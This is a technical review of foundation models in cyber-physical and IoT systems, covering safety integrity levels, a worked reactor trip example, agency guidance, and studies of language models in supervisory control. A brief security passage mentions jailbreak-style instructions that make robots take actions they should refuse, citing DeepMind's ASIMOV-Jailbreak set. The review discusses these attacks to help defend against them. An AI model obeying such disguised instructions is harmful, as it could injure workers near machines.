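# Foundation models in cyber-physical and IoT systems: safety and reliability requirements and where current models fall short

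## Cyber-physical systems and the foundation models used in them

A cyber-physical system (CPS) uses computers to sense and act on a physical process. Power grids, chemical reactors, cars and factory robots are examples. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of networked devices with sensors or actuators, from electricity meters to door locks. An actuator, such as a motor or a valve, turns a command into a physical effect. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control processes in industry and infrastructure. The terms overlap considerably. For example, a pumping station with networked sensors fits all three.

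An error in a cyber-physical system can injure people or stop an essential service. Companies and researchers now propose using foundation models, the broad class of AI models that includes those behind chatbots, for forecasting, fault detection, operator advice and direct control in these systems. Whether a model may be used for a given job depends on much more than its accuracy.

### The loop from sensing to action

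*Foundation Models for CPS-IoT* (Baris, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes cyber-physical systems as loops with four stages: perception, cognition, communication and action. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) lists their main parts as sensors, a control unit, actuators and a network that carries data between them.

In a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat, for example, a probe may measure the temperature every second. The control unit compares each reading with the intended temperature and calculates how much cooling the reactor needs. It then sends a command over the network to a valve on the cooling-water pipe, and the valve opens a little further. The next reading shows the effect, and the loop repeats.

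A home gas boiler with a wireless thermostat runs the same loop. The thermostat measures the room temperature, determines that the house needs heat and sends a radio signal to the boiler, which opens its gas valve and lights the burner. A second sensor monitors the flame, and the boiler shuts off the gas if the flame goes out.

Each action changes the next measurement, so an error in one part of the loop affects the rest. If the reactor's probe reads five degrees too low, the control unit reduces cooling until the reading reaches the target. The reactor is then five degrees too hot, but the operator's screen shows the target temperature.

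### Why engineers want foundation models

The first machine-learning models in these loops each did one task. Engineers trained them on labelled data, meaning recordings marked with the right answer ("worn bearing", "person walking"). Such labels are scarce because few people can look at a vibration trace and name the fault behind it. Baris and colleagues point out that labelling on the spot is intrusive, invades privacy and produces poor-quality labels.

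The second difficulty is that these models transfer poorly to new sites. A model often depends on the sampling rate and sensor placement in its training data, which vary between sites. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* that models trained in one environment or application often fail in others. A company with forty plants may therefore have to collect data and retrain the model for each one.

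A foundation model is trained on broad data, mostly without labels, and then adapted to many tasks. During training, a program might hide part of a sensor recording, have the model fill the gap, and adjust the model based on its error. Nobody has to label the recording, and unlabelled sensor data are plentiful. Engineers can then adapt the model with a small labelled dataset, steer it with written instructions, or use it unchanged on data it wasn't trained on, which researchers call zero-shot use.

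The appeal of foundation models is clearest in forecasting. *$t_0$* (2026), a report on one such model, describes the older practice of fitting and manually tuning a model for each dataset, then refitting it as the data changed. That is hard to do when a series is short, as *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes. A newly installed pump, for example, has almost no history, but a pretrained model can produce a forecast for it on the first day.

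Baris and colleagues wrote in 2024 that attempts to apply forecasting models to unfamiliar kinds of sensor data often failed. Engineers also need labelled data from a site both to train a model and to test it there. A foundation model removes only the need for training data, so a plant that collects no labelled data can run the model but cannot tell how well it works.

### Four kinds of model and their jobs

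Developers train time-series foundation models on many series of numbers recorded over time, and engineers use them to forecast, fill gaps or find anomalies. One example is Timestral, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026. According to *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles IA de prévision*, the largest version has 209 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a large language model has. It cuts a series into patches of 32 time steps and forecasts up to 1,024 steps in one pass. For each step it gives 21 quantiles instead of a single value. The 90% quantile, for instance, is the level that the real value should stay below nine times out of ten. The model also accepts facts known in advance, such as a planned shutdown. Menow's *Mistral lance Timestral* (2026) gives the example of an expected rise that no longer looks like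 an anomaly.

Embedding models summarise a stretch of sensor signal as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar events should get similar embeddings. Engineers then train a small second model, with comparatively few labels, to map the embedding to the answer they want. One example is LSM, a 2024 model for wearable health tracking that combines signals from several sensors. This group overlaps with the first. MOMENT, an open-source model family from the same year, produces embeddings but can also forecast, fill gaps and flag anomalies, depending on what engineers attach to it.

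Large language models take in and produce text, and many now accept images too. Wei and colleagues distinguish three ways of using them with IoT data. The simplest is to put the readings and an instruction into a prompt. The second is to use an agent, which adds memory, planning and access to software tools, so that it can diagnose a failing machine, order the part and schedule the repair, for example. The third is to train the model further on data from the relevant field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a current example of a language model working as an agent. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a contest for simulated household robots, assigned 14 tasks to an agent built on Astra. The agent could solve some tasks that the entry's trained robot policy could not.

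*FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, notes that a pure forecaster cannot answer most questions an operator might ask, because it has no language interface and no way to represent answer options. On the forecasting questions, however, a forecaster with about 200 million parameters was not clearly worse than the leading language models.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes such a model as a policy π(A | o), which gives the probability of each possible chunk A of the next H actions, given an observation o. The observation contains the current images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint positions. Chunks are needed because many VLAs compute only a few times per second, while the robot needs tens of commands per second.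 If a model computes twice a second and the robot takes 50 commands a second, each chunk must cover at least 25 commands. The last of these is based on an image about half a second old, and a person can step into the robot's path in that time.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA, the model of the same name, on November 10. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot used the model for kitting, taking metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and laying them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96% success rate.

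Developers often combine these models. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a reasoning model that plans a task in steps and uses a VLA to carry out the movements. InfluxData (2026), a database company, has built Amazon's forecasting model Chronos-2 into a database service so that software agents can use its forecasts. An agent might recommend moving electrical loads away from a predicted peak, or trigger a response itself. A person can reject a recommendation based on a poor forecast, but a response triggered by an agent bypasses that check, as does the output of a VLA, which directly controls movement.

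### Accuracy, reliability, safety and security

These four words are close in everyday speech, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Accuracy is how often or how closely a model's outputs match the right answers on a set of test cases. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Security is protection against deliberate interference.

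A model monitoring the reactor can be very accurate and still unsafe. Suppose the reactor overheats five times in a year, for ten minutes each time, and a model labels every minute as "normal" or "overheating". A model that always outputs "normal" is right for 525,550 of the year's 525,600 minutes. Its accuracy is 99.99%, yet it misses all five emergencies. Few trained models are that crude, but training that minimises the average error favours similar behaviour because it gives very little weight to 50 minutes in half a million. Forecasting models have the same weakness when their score is an average over mostly quiet days.

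A system can also be safe or reliable without being both. A boiler that shuts off its gas whenever the flame flickers is safe but unreliable, because it often fails to heat the home. A robot arm that repeats a fast movement ten thousand times without a fault is reliable, but it is dangerous if its path crosses a walkway.

If the 96% Mercedes-Benz figure is the success rate per attempt, 40 attempts in a thousand fail. Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, said that closing the remaining gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. But the figure measures how often the robot completes the job, not how safely it works. Leaving a bracket in the bin and hitting a worker's arm would both count as failures, though only the second is a safety matter. A robot could also fill its tray correctly and hit someone on the way.

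Security concerns failures that someone causes deliberately. An attacker might falsify a sensor reading, or word an instruction so that a robot carries out an action it should refuse. DeepMind published a set of such disguised instructions, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, together with its new model. An attack can injure someone, so a security failure can become a safety failure. The two still require different evidence, because an attacker looks for the input that does the most damage, while the way a worn probe fails does not depend on what the model does with its readings.

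### Distribution shift, sensor faults and safe states

Distribution shift is one of the two problems that models in the loop usually face. It is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The reactor's operators might change to a new raw material that reacts faster, or a cold winter might chill the cooling water below any temperature in the training data. In both cases the sensors are accurate, but the conditions they measure have changed. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that, in robotics, some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after even minor alterations to the scene.

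A sensor fault is a measurement error with a physical cause. A probe can drift from the true value, freeze at its last reading or drop samples when a connection comes loose. The data are then wrong, even though the quantity being measured may not have changed.

A change in a physical process and a sensor fault can look identical in a model's input data. A temperature reading that rises slowly over a week may mean that the reactor is getting hotter and needs more cooling, or that the probe is ageing and needs to be replaced. Readings from one probe often cannot show which is happening, but a second probe or a calculation of how much heat the reaction can physically produce often can.

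When nobody can detect an error in time, the system needs a safe state, a condition in which the process does no harm. For the boiler, this is a closed gas valve. For the reactor, it might be a closed feed, full cooling and released pressure, and for a robot bolted to the floor, it is usually standing still. Some systems have no safe state that they can reach immediately. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone beside it. A model's errors matter more in these systems because switching the model off is not enough.

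### Requirements beyond accuracy

A model that takes part in such a loop has to satisfy eight requirements that an average score does not cover.

- Correct reading of sensors. A reading of 80 means one thing in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Sampling rate, gain and the sensor's position also change what a number means, and a model that receives only a column of figures has none of this information.
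- Timeliness. A correct command that arrives after the reactor has overheated is of no use. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to every command, and Baris and colleagues measured long delays when they ran general models on a phone.
- Robustness. Performance has to hold up under distribution shift and sensor faults, within limits that someone has written down.
- Repeatability. The same input should lead to the same output, or to outputs that differ too little to matter. Many language models and VLAs involve random sampling, so two runs can differ.
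- Warning of error. The model, or a separate monitor, has to signal when an output is not trustworthy. Forecast quantiles help, but a model can give a narrow range around a value that comes from a frozen probe.
- Evidence of rare failure. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by how rarely they may fail. A thousand successful trials reveal little about a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand.
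- Verifiability. For some properties engineers want a proof that covers every permitted input. Most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters, which makes proofs about the whole model very hard.
- Control of changes. Test results belong to one version of a model in one setting. A supplier can update a model on a cloud server without anyone at the plant touching a machine, and the earlier results may then no longer apply.

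## Setting the safety requirement and the model's role

How strictly a model must meet these requirements depends on the harm its errors could cause and on what else would prevent that harm. A poor forecast of tomorrow's electricity use may cost a company money, while a failure to shut down an overheating reactor may kill people. Engineers therefore start with the hazard and work out how often a protective function can be allowed to fail before they ask whether a model could perform it.

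### From a hazard to a permitted failure rate

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a chemical reaction that gives off heat. In a hazard analysis, a team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen if a flow stopped, a valve stuck or a temperature rose. For each dangerous sequence of events, they record the cause, the consequence and the equipment that should prevent it.

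The results feed into IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software. The specification of each function has two parts (IEC, 2022). The hazard analysis determines what the function must do, and a risk assessment determines how likely it must be to succeed. In IEC's example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and this function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150.

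The risk assessment needs a tolerable rate for each kind of accident. The IEC defines tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Companies and regulators therefore have to choose the rate, because it can't be measured.

Most plants rely on more than one safeguard. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes layers of protection that act as an accident develops. In the reactor, the ordinary control loop acts first. If it fails, an alarm alerts the operator, an automatic trip shuts the process down, and a relief valve releases the pressure. Each layer stops some of the dangerous events that reach it, so fewer reach the next one.

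For a layer that the plant rarely needs, engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the layer fails when called on. Suppose a relief valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. The valve is then stuck without anyone knowing for about six months in every 50 years, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of failing if the pressure rises at a random moment. Testing twice as often would halve that chance, which is why PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, lists the test interval among the main variables in the calculation.

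Other functions work almost constantly. A robot that must slow down whenever someone comes near may need its speed limiter hundreds of times a day, and a failure could injure a person long before the next test. IEC 61508 therefore limits the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions with more than one demand a year. The standard sorts both measures into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which the manufacturers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs reprint as follows.

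| Level | Rarely used: failures per demand | Often or always in use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

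A speed limiter at SIL 2 may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours of continuous operation, or about 114 years.

### Worked example: the reactor's trip function

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets out several numerical and qualitative methods for choosing a safety integrity level (SIL). A simple numerical method multiplies the rate of dangerous events by the probability that each protection layer fails.

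If the reactor loses its cooling, the contents heat up. The reaction then speeds up and gives off still more heat, which chemists call a runaway. The following figures are illustrative:

- The reactor loses cooling 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
- The relief valve fails in 1 of 100 demands.
- The company tolerates 5 uncontrolled runaways in a million years.

With only the relief valve, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 runaways a year, which is 200 times the tolerable rate. The company needs another layer, a trip function that closes the feed and opens a backup cooling supply when the temperature passes a limit. Its PFD follows from the tolerable rate:

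0.1 × 0.01 × PFD = 0.000005, so PFD = 0.005

The trip may fail in at most 1 of 200 demands, which puts it in the SIL 2 band.

This figure covers the whole function: the temperature probe, the decision logic and the valves. If the valves account for 0.003 and the probe for 0.001, only 0.001 is left for the logic. A model that replaced the logic would have to meet that stricter figure. For the same reason, a model cannot have a SIL by itself, because a SIL applies to a complete function in a particular plant.

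The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose one cooling loss in a thousand comes from a fire that also disables the trip and the relief valve. Those fires alone would cause 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 runaways a year, 20 times the tolerable rate, however good the trip is. A model can create the same dependence between layers. If one model both controls the cooling and triggers the trip, a single wrong temperature estimate can cause the emergency and prevent the trip.

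A model that plays no part in the trip can still change how reliable the trip must be. If a new controller loses control of the cooling once a year instead of once in ten years, the trip needs a PFD of 0.0005, which falls in SIL 3.

A system with a low calculated PFD can still contain design errors. IEC distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn valve, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, software or maintenance and recur whenever the same conditions do. Most errors of a trained model are systematic. A model that misreads a frozen probe will tend to misread the next frozen probe too, and an annual test with healthy probes will not reveal the problem. To limit systematic failures, IEC 61508 sets requirements for how developers specify, build and check a system, which become stricter as the SIL rises.

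### The rest of the specification

A safety trip that activates in 199 of 200 emergencies is useless if it always activates too late. Specifications often omit details such as the required response time, with serious results. The IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which the UK's Health and Safety Executive traced 44% mainly to the specification, 20% to changes after commissioning, and only 15% to design and implementation.

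For the reactor's trip, the specification needs at least four more entries.

- **Deadline.** Brown (2000), of the Health and Safety Executive, uses the term "process safety time", the time between a failure and the accident it would cause if nothing intervened. If a runaway becomes unstoppable four minutes after the cooling fails, and closing the feed and starting the backup cooling takes three minutes to have an effect, one minute remains to detect the problem and decide.
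- **Operating conditions.** The PFD holds only for stated raw materials, production rates and cooling-water temperatures. The list should cover start-up and shutdown, when incidents are especially common in chemical plants.
- **Behaviour with a failed sensor.** If the only temperature probe stops sending data, the trip should bring the reactor to its safe state. This makes false shutdowns more likely, so plants often install three probes and trip when two of them show a dangerous temperature.
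- **Audit trail.** After each trip, or each failure to trip, investigators need the readings, the decision, the time and the version of the software. For a model on a supplier's server, the operator has to secure access to these records by contract.

Conventional trip logic can meet all four with a few lines of code and a comparison against a fixed limit. The case for using a model here is therefore weak unless a fixed limit cannot detect the danger, such as a person in a robot's path.

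### Five roles for a model

The same model can face very different requirements depending on its job. In the reactor plant, it could take any of five roles.

An offline engineering aid helps people design or maintain the plant but has no connection to the running plant. During the hazard analysis, a language model might suggest causes of cooling loss. Engineers can check its suggestions without time pressure, though they may not notice a hazard it leaves out.

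An adviser receives data from the running plant and gives information to a person who makes the decisions. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes part of such a system at two gas power plants. An early prototype used an image-reading model to reconstruct the plant's control logic from 6,979 pages of printouts, but only about half the connections it extracted were correct. The developers then learned from controls engineers that the original design software could export the same information in structured form. They now recommend that conventional software retrieve the technical evidence and that the language model interpret the operator's question and explain the answer.

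A supervised controller proposes actions that a person or an independent program checks before conventional equipment carries them out. It might suggest a new temperature setpoint, which is the target for the ordinary control loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of the field, favours this arrangement, with the model choosing targets or operating modes and a certified layer guaranteeing safe execution.

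An autonomous controller acts without a separate check of each action. In most robots that run a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the model is close to this role because nobody can approve each movement command in time. Separate safety functions can still stop the robot.

In the last role, the model performs the safety function itself. It would decide when to trip the reactor, and its errors would count directly towards the PFD of 0.005.

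Many companies have not worked out which of these roles their models already play. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored the survey, so they had an interest in showing a gap.

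### Where models sit in a plant's network

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from sensors and valves at the bottom to office computers at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses these levels to show where AI is typically deployed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published this guidance in December 2025 with eight other agencies from seven countries.

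| Purdue level | What it contains | Typical AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervision of one process | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision and records for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
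| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows and data analysis |

Time-series foundation models fit best at levels 2 and 3, where plants keep long records and a forecast can take a few seconds. Embedding models suit the same levels, and small ones can run at level 1. CISA says language models usually belong at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working with data exported from the plant. Fu and Gabriel's assistant is an exception that runs on site because the plants restrict the export of operational data.

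The guidance's table does not include VLAs. A VLA does the work of a level 1 controller, but commands from a cloud-based one such as Gemini Robotics 2.5 have to enter the plant from outside. This conflicts with the agencies' advice to send data out of the control network without giving AI systems permanent inbound access.

A model at a high level can still cause harm. CISA mentions maintenance scheduling as a use for language models. If a model in the business network extended the relief valve's test interval from one year to two, the valve's probability of failure on demand would rise from 0.01 to 0.02. Even though the model never sent a command to the reactor, the expected rate of runaways would double to 10 in a million years.

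### What the nine agencies advise

The guidance has four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI and consider whether a given use makes sense in operational technology, where an established tool may do the job. They should also set up governance and testing, and build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the system.

Its risk table lists ten problems with their possible effects and remedies. Some concern the model or its data: cyberattacks, poor data quality, drift away from the training data, outputs that nobody can explain and unreliable decisions. Others concern the organisation around it. False alarms can overload operators, and people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run the plant without it. The rest cover regulation, incompatible equipment and added complexity.

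In the table's firmest statement, listed under reliability, the agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. They cite no failure rates or experiments for this judgement.

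The sentence rules out only the last of the five roles for language models; the others remain possible, with conditions. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to define thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also want logs that record the AI's inputs and outputs and distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines.

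One of the guidance's examples shows how easily a specification can miss the main danger. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could injure someone or cut off power, but the example addresses this only indirectly, by requiring "reliable predictive failure detection".

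The guidance is voluntary. In spring 2026, agencies from five of the same countries followed it with advice on AI agents in critical infrastructure and defence. According to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026), the agencies recommend introducing agents step by step, with close monitoring and human oversight.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers a finer classification than the agencies' yes or no. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Developers can follow its classification as an example, but it does not certify anything.

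The first half of the scheme is the usage level, which depends on the AI's connection to a safety function:

- **A1:** the AI is part of the safety system and can make its decisions automatically.
- **A2:** the AI is part of the safety system but does not make such decisions. It might diagnose faults in the equipment.
- **B1 and B2:** developers use the AI only while building the safety system. In B1 the resulting function can make automatic decisions, and in B2 it cannot.
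- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs it.
- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of sufficient separation and control of its behaviour.

The other half is the technology class. Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can close the gap. No known methods can close it for Class III.

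At level D, developers can use existing risk-reduction methods with technology of any class. At all other levels, Class II technology must meet extra requirements, and for Class III the report identifies no set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk enough. Models at levels A to C must also finish learning before they go into use.

According to TR 5469, deep-learning models more likely belong in Class II or III. All the foundation models in this field are deep-learning models. A small forecaster with one narrow task could perhaps reach Class II, since engineers can state what a correct forecast is and test it under listed conditions. A language model or VLA with billions of parameters and an open-ended range of inputs is much closer to Class III. The five roles then correspond roughly to these levels:

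| Role | Usage level | Position of a Class III model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline aid in building a safety system | B1 or B2 | No sufficient methods known |
| Adviser | C or D | Acceptable only at D |
| Supervised controller | C, or D with strong separation | Acceptable only at D |
| Autonomous controller | C, or D with strong separation | Acceptable only at D |
| Safety function | A1, or A2 for diagnosis only | No sufficient methods known |

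The first row looks too strict for some uses. If a language model drafts the code for a trip, engineers can review the code with established methods, even though they cannot review the model that way. The technical report similarly allows engineers to treat knowledge extracted from a trained model as Class I if they validate it.

C and D are harder to tell apart. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to a system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. Two small models, neither a foundation model, estimate the size of a leak and forecast where the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration reaches the flammable range. If the concentration does reach that range, a conventional emergency shutdown takes over, independently of the AI.

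Flehmig and colleagues place their system at level D because its faults cannot disable the shutdown, but level C seems to fit better. The system is meant to let operators prevent situations that would trigger the shutdown. Doing so would change the shutdown's demand rate, which is TR 5469's example of level C. A falsely reassuring forecast could also delay the operators and make a shutdown more likely. For a language model in the same position, the choice between levels C and D would determine whether TR 5469 offers any route to approval.

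A plant operator can argue for level D by designing the safety function for the worst demand rate the model could cause. In the reactor example, that might mean a SIL 3 trip that can handle one cooling loss a year. Conventional software would also have to prevent the model from causing cooling losses more often than that.

### Is the agencies' caution justified?

For safety decisions themselves, the available evidence supports the agencies. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) asked four language models whether to allow commands to industrial machines. The right answer often depended on the state of the machine. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when a protective light beam is clear but dangerous when someone has interrupted it. The test included 15 pairs of cases, and the two cases in each pair had the same command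 but opposite correct answers.

Without the machine's state, no model could reliably tell the two cases in each pair apart, because they looked identical. One model allowed every command and another refused every command. With the state and the safety rules in the prompt, the models got between 0 and 13 of the 15 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15. This was guaranteed, because the same rules defined the correct answers, but it shows that a language model is unnecessary when engineers can write the rule down. The test was small, and its models had at most 24 billion parameters. Stronger models may do better, but they would still need the machine's state. A related test, AdmitBench, checks industrial advice against a description of the plant.

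The case for supervised control is stronger. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, placed language models above the basic control loops of a simulated chemical plant. A model could change setpoints within limits, switch on protective controls that engineers had already designed, run an approved procedure, shut the plant down or do nothing. It could not move a valve directly. A separate program checked every proposal and simulated the results of the larger interventions.

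Basic control alone kept the plant within its hard limits in 24 of 39 runs with disturbances or changes of target. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, the plant stayed within them in all 39. The study tested four configurations across three models, and only 3 of their 156 runs ended in an automatic shutdown. Removing the checks from the best configuration did not change its results.

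Alhazmi concludes that these results contradict the view that language models are too unpredictable for use in or above a safety-critical loop. The results challenge the agencies' advice to limit active control without a human in the loop, because no person approved the actions. They do not contradict the sentence about safety decisions, because the plant's automatic shutdown remained in place and Alhazmi claims no SIL for the model.

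Conventional methods did equally well at keeping the plant within its limits. The plant's engineered advanced control succeeded in all 39 runs, and a fixed table of rules, using the same interface, matched the model's outcome. The model was clearly better at diagnosis, identifying the cause in all 15 of the most dangerous runs, while the rule table did so in 2. This supports using the model as an adviser at least as much as it supports giving it control. But the simulation included no sensor faults, which can make diagnosis much harder.

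The models often acted when they should have done nothing. In 60 runs that needed no intervention, they intervened 42 times, and one of these interventions led to a shutdown. Real plants have many more minor disturbances than emergencies. If a plant had 50 minor disturbances a year and the models caused a shutdown in 1 of 60, they would add about 0.8 shutdowns a year. For the reactor, where severe cooling losses happen once in ten years, the added shutdowns could outweigh the models' benefit. If each of those extra events needed the reactor's trip, the trip would have to reach SIL 3. This estimate is very weak because it rests on one shutdown, and the best configuration caused none in its 15 runs of this kind. Still, a plant would need to measure how often the models cause shutdowns before setting the requirement for its trip.

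*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports more mixed results from a second simulation, in which a language model set new purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes and a conventional controller carried them out. When the column had to reach a new target away from its usual operating point, the accumulated error in the most favourable conditions was about a third of what it was with the conventional controller alone. The error was about ten times that of the conventional controller alone when the column had to hold steady against disturbances.

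The independent check mattered more here than in Alhazmi's study. Before accepting a target, a program simulated the next 30 minutes and tested the result against nine limits. This greatly reduced the error in the worst cases, where the model had stopped targeting the required purity. But the check usually intervened because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so it also blocked reasonable proposals. Rosenthal recommends conventional control for steady operation and a checked language model only where the plant needs new targets.

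Human approval, the agencies' main condition, is also not a complete safeguard. TR 5469 warns that a human supervisor sometimes does not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. Its example is a driver who does not notice ice on the road and takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious. In the reactor, an operator with one minute to act may not have time to question a model's diagnosis.

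On this evidence, the reactor's trip should stay conventional and independent of any foundation model. A language model could explain alarms to the operator or propose setpoints within fixed limits. If it proposes setpoints, the company may need a SIL 3 trip instead of a SIL 2 one, and should consider the cost of that trip when deciding whether to use the model.

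## Checking that the model can read the sensors and answer in time

Once a company has chosen a role for a model, it can start by testing whether the model interprets the sensor readings correctly and answers while someone can still use the answer. These tests come first because every later test relies on both properties.

### Why sensor data are harder to read than text

Two sensors can produce very different numbers for the same physical state, whereas a typed word has the same letters whatever the keyboard. Baris and colleagues list several causes: the sampling rate, the gain (how strongly the instrument amplifies the signal), the rounding of values, and the sensor's location and orientation.

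The sampling rate is the simplest case. *HALO* (Ding, Zhang and Ouyang, 2026) examined 17 sets of movement recordings from phones, watches and other body-worn sensors. The devices took between 20 and 100 readings a second, so four seconds of walking produced 80 to 400 readings. A model that counts readings instead of seconds would treat the same walking as different movements. In the reactor, a rise of one degree per reading is an emergency if the probe reports every second, but may be a normal warm-up if it reports every five minutes.

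Models are also sensitive to how a sensor is worn. *Generalizable framework of eating episode detection on free-living wrist-worn wearable data* (2026) notes that moving a sensor to the other wrist, or turning it round, changes the signal for identical eating motions and makes models less accurate. According to *DiffusionRef-IMU* (2026), comparative studies show that switching to another model does not remove this sensitivity.

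Developers can train a model to tolerate a variation they know about. *IMU4D* (2026) reconstructs a person's movements from a few body-worn sensors, and its position error varied by only 0.16 millimetres when the sensors moved to the other side of the body. But with a single wrist sensor, the error in the person's overall path reached 289 millimetres, because no sensor near the hips recorded where the body was going.

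Many models handle differences in gain by normalising each stretch of signal. They subtract its mean μ and divide by its standard deviation σ:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

Normalisation also removes the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it removes the absolute level too. The readings 80, 81, 82 and 180, 181, 182 both become −1.22, 0, 1.22. Forecasting models usually add the level back at the end, but a fault detector that receives only normalised values cannot tell a reactor at 80 degrees from one at 180. Ding and colleagues normalise this way, which makes sense for recognising walking, where the shape of the signal matters more than its level.

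The HALO model also splits recordings into segments measured in seconds instead of number of readings, and it receives a short written description of each sensor, such as its axis and position on the body. It chose the correct activity from 87 options 42.0% of the time without training on the new datasets, compared with 28.3% for the general-purpose model MOMENT. On two further datasets, whose sensors or activities differed greatly from the training data, every model's accuracy fell sharply. A small amount of labelled data from the new setting helped HALO considerably.

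Engineers can look for these problems with recordings they already have. They can halve a recording's sampling rate or convert its units, tell the model about the change, and check that its answer stays the same. They can also add 100 degrees to every reading and check that the answer changes.

### How a signal becomes tokens

Most foundation models process their input as a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. A temperature curve has no natural units like these, so developers have to choose how to divide it. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* distinguishes two main methods.

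The first is quantisation, which divides the range of values into steps and turns each reading into the number of its step. This limits the resolution. If a developer divides 0 to 400 degrees into 1,000 steps, each step covers 0.4 degrees, and a drift smaller than that may not change the model's input.

The second method is patching, which combines several consecutive readings into one token. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (Pichler, Podest and colleagues, 2026) compares nine forecasting models, which use patches of 16, 32 or 64 readings. Patches save a lot of computation because many models compare every token with every other. A history of 8,192 readings requires about 67 million comparisons with one token per reading, but only about 66,000 with patches of 32.

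Patching has three costs:

- **Detail.** A patch blends its readings together. *Zeus* (2026) reports that MOMENT became over 20% worse at filling gaps when single readings were missing instead of whole patches, although single gaps should be easier to fill. A loose connection in a plant can easily produce such gaps.
- **Frequency.** Cutting a signal at sharp edges makes frequencies appear that were not in the original and loses information about those that were, as *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) shows. This matters for rotating machines, where the frequency of a vibration can identify the damaged part. In a bearing recording used by Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, pulses at about 107 per second point to the outer ring and pulses at 162 to the inner one.
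- **Delay.** At one reading per second, a patch of 32 takes 32 seconds to fill. The reactor's trip function has one minute to detect a problem and decide, so a model that waits for complete patches could use up half of it before starting to calculate.

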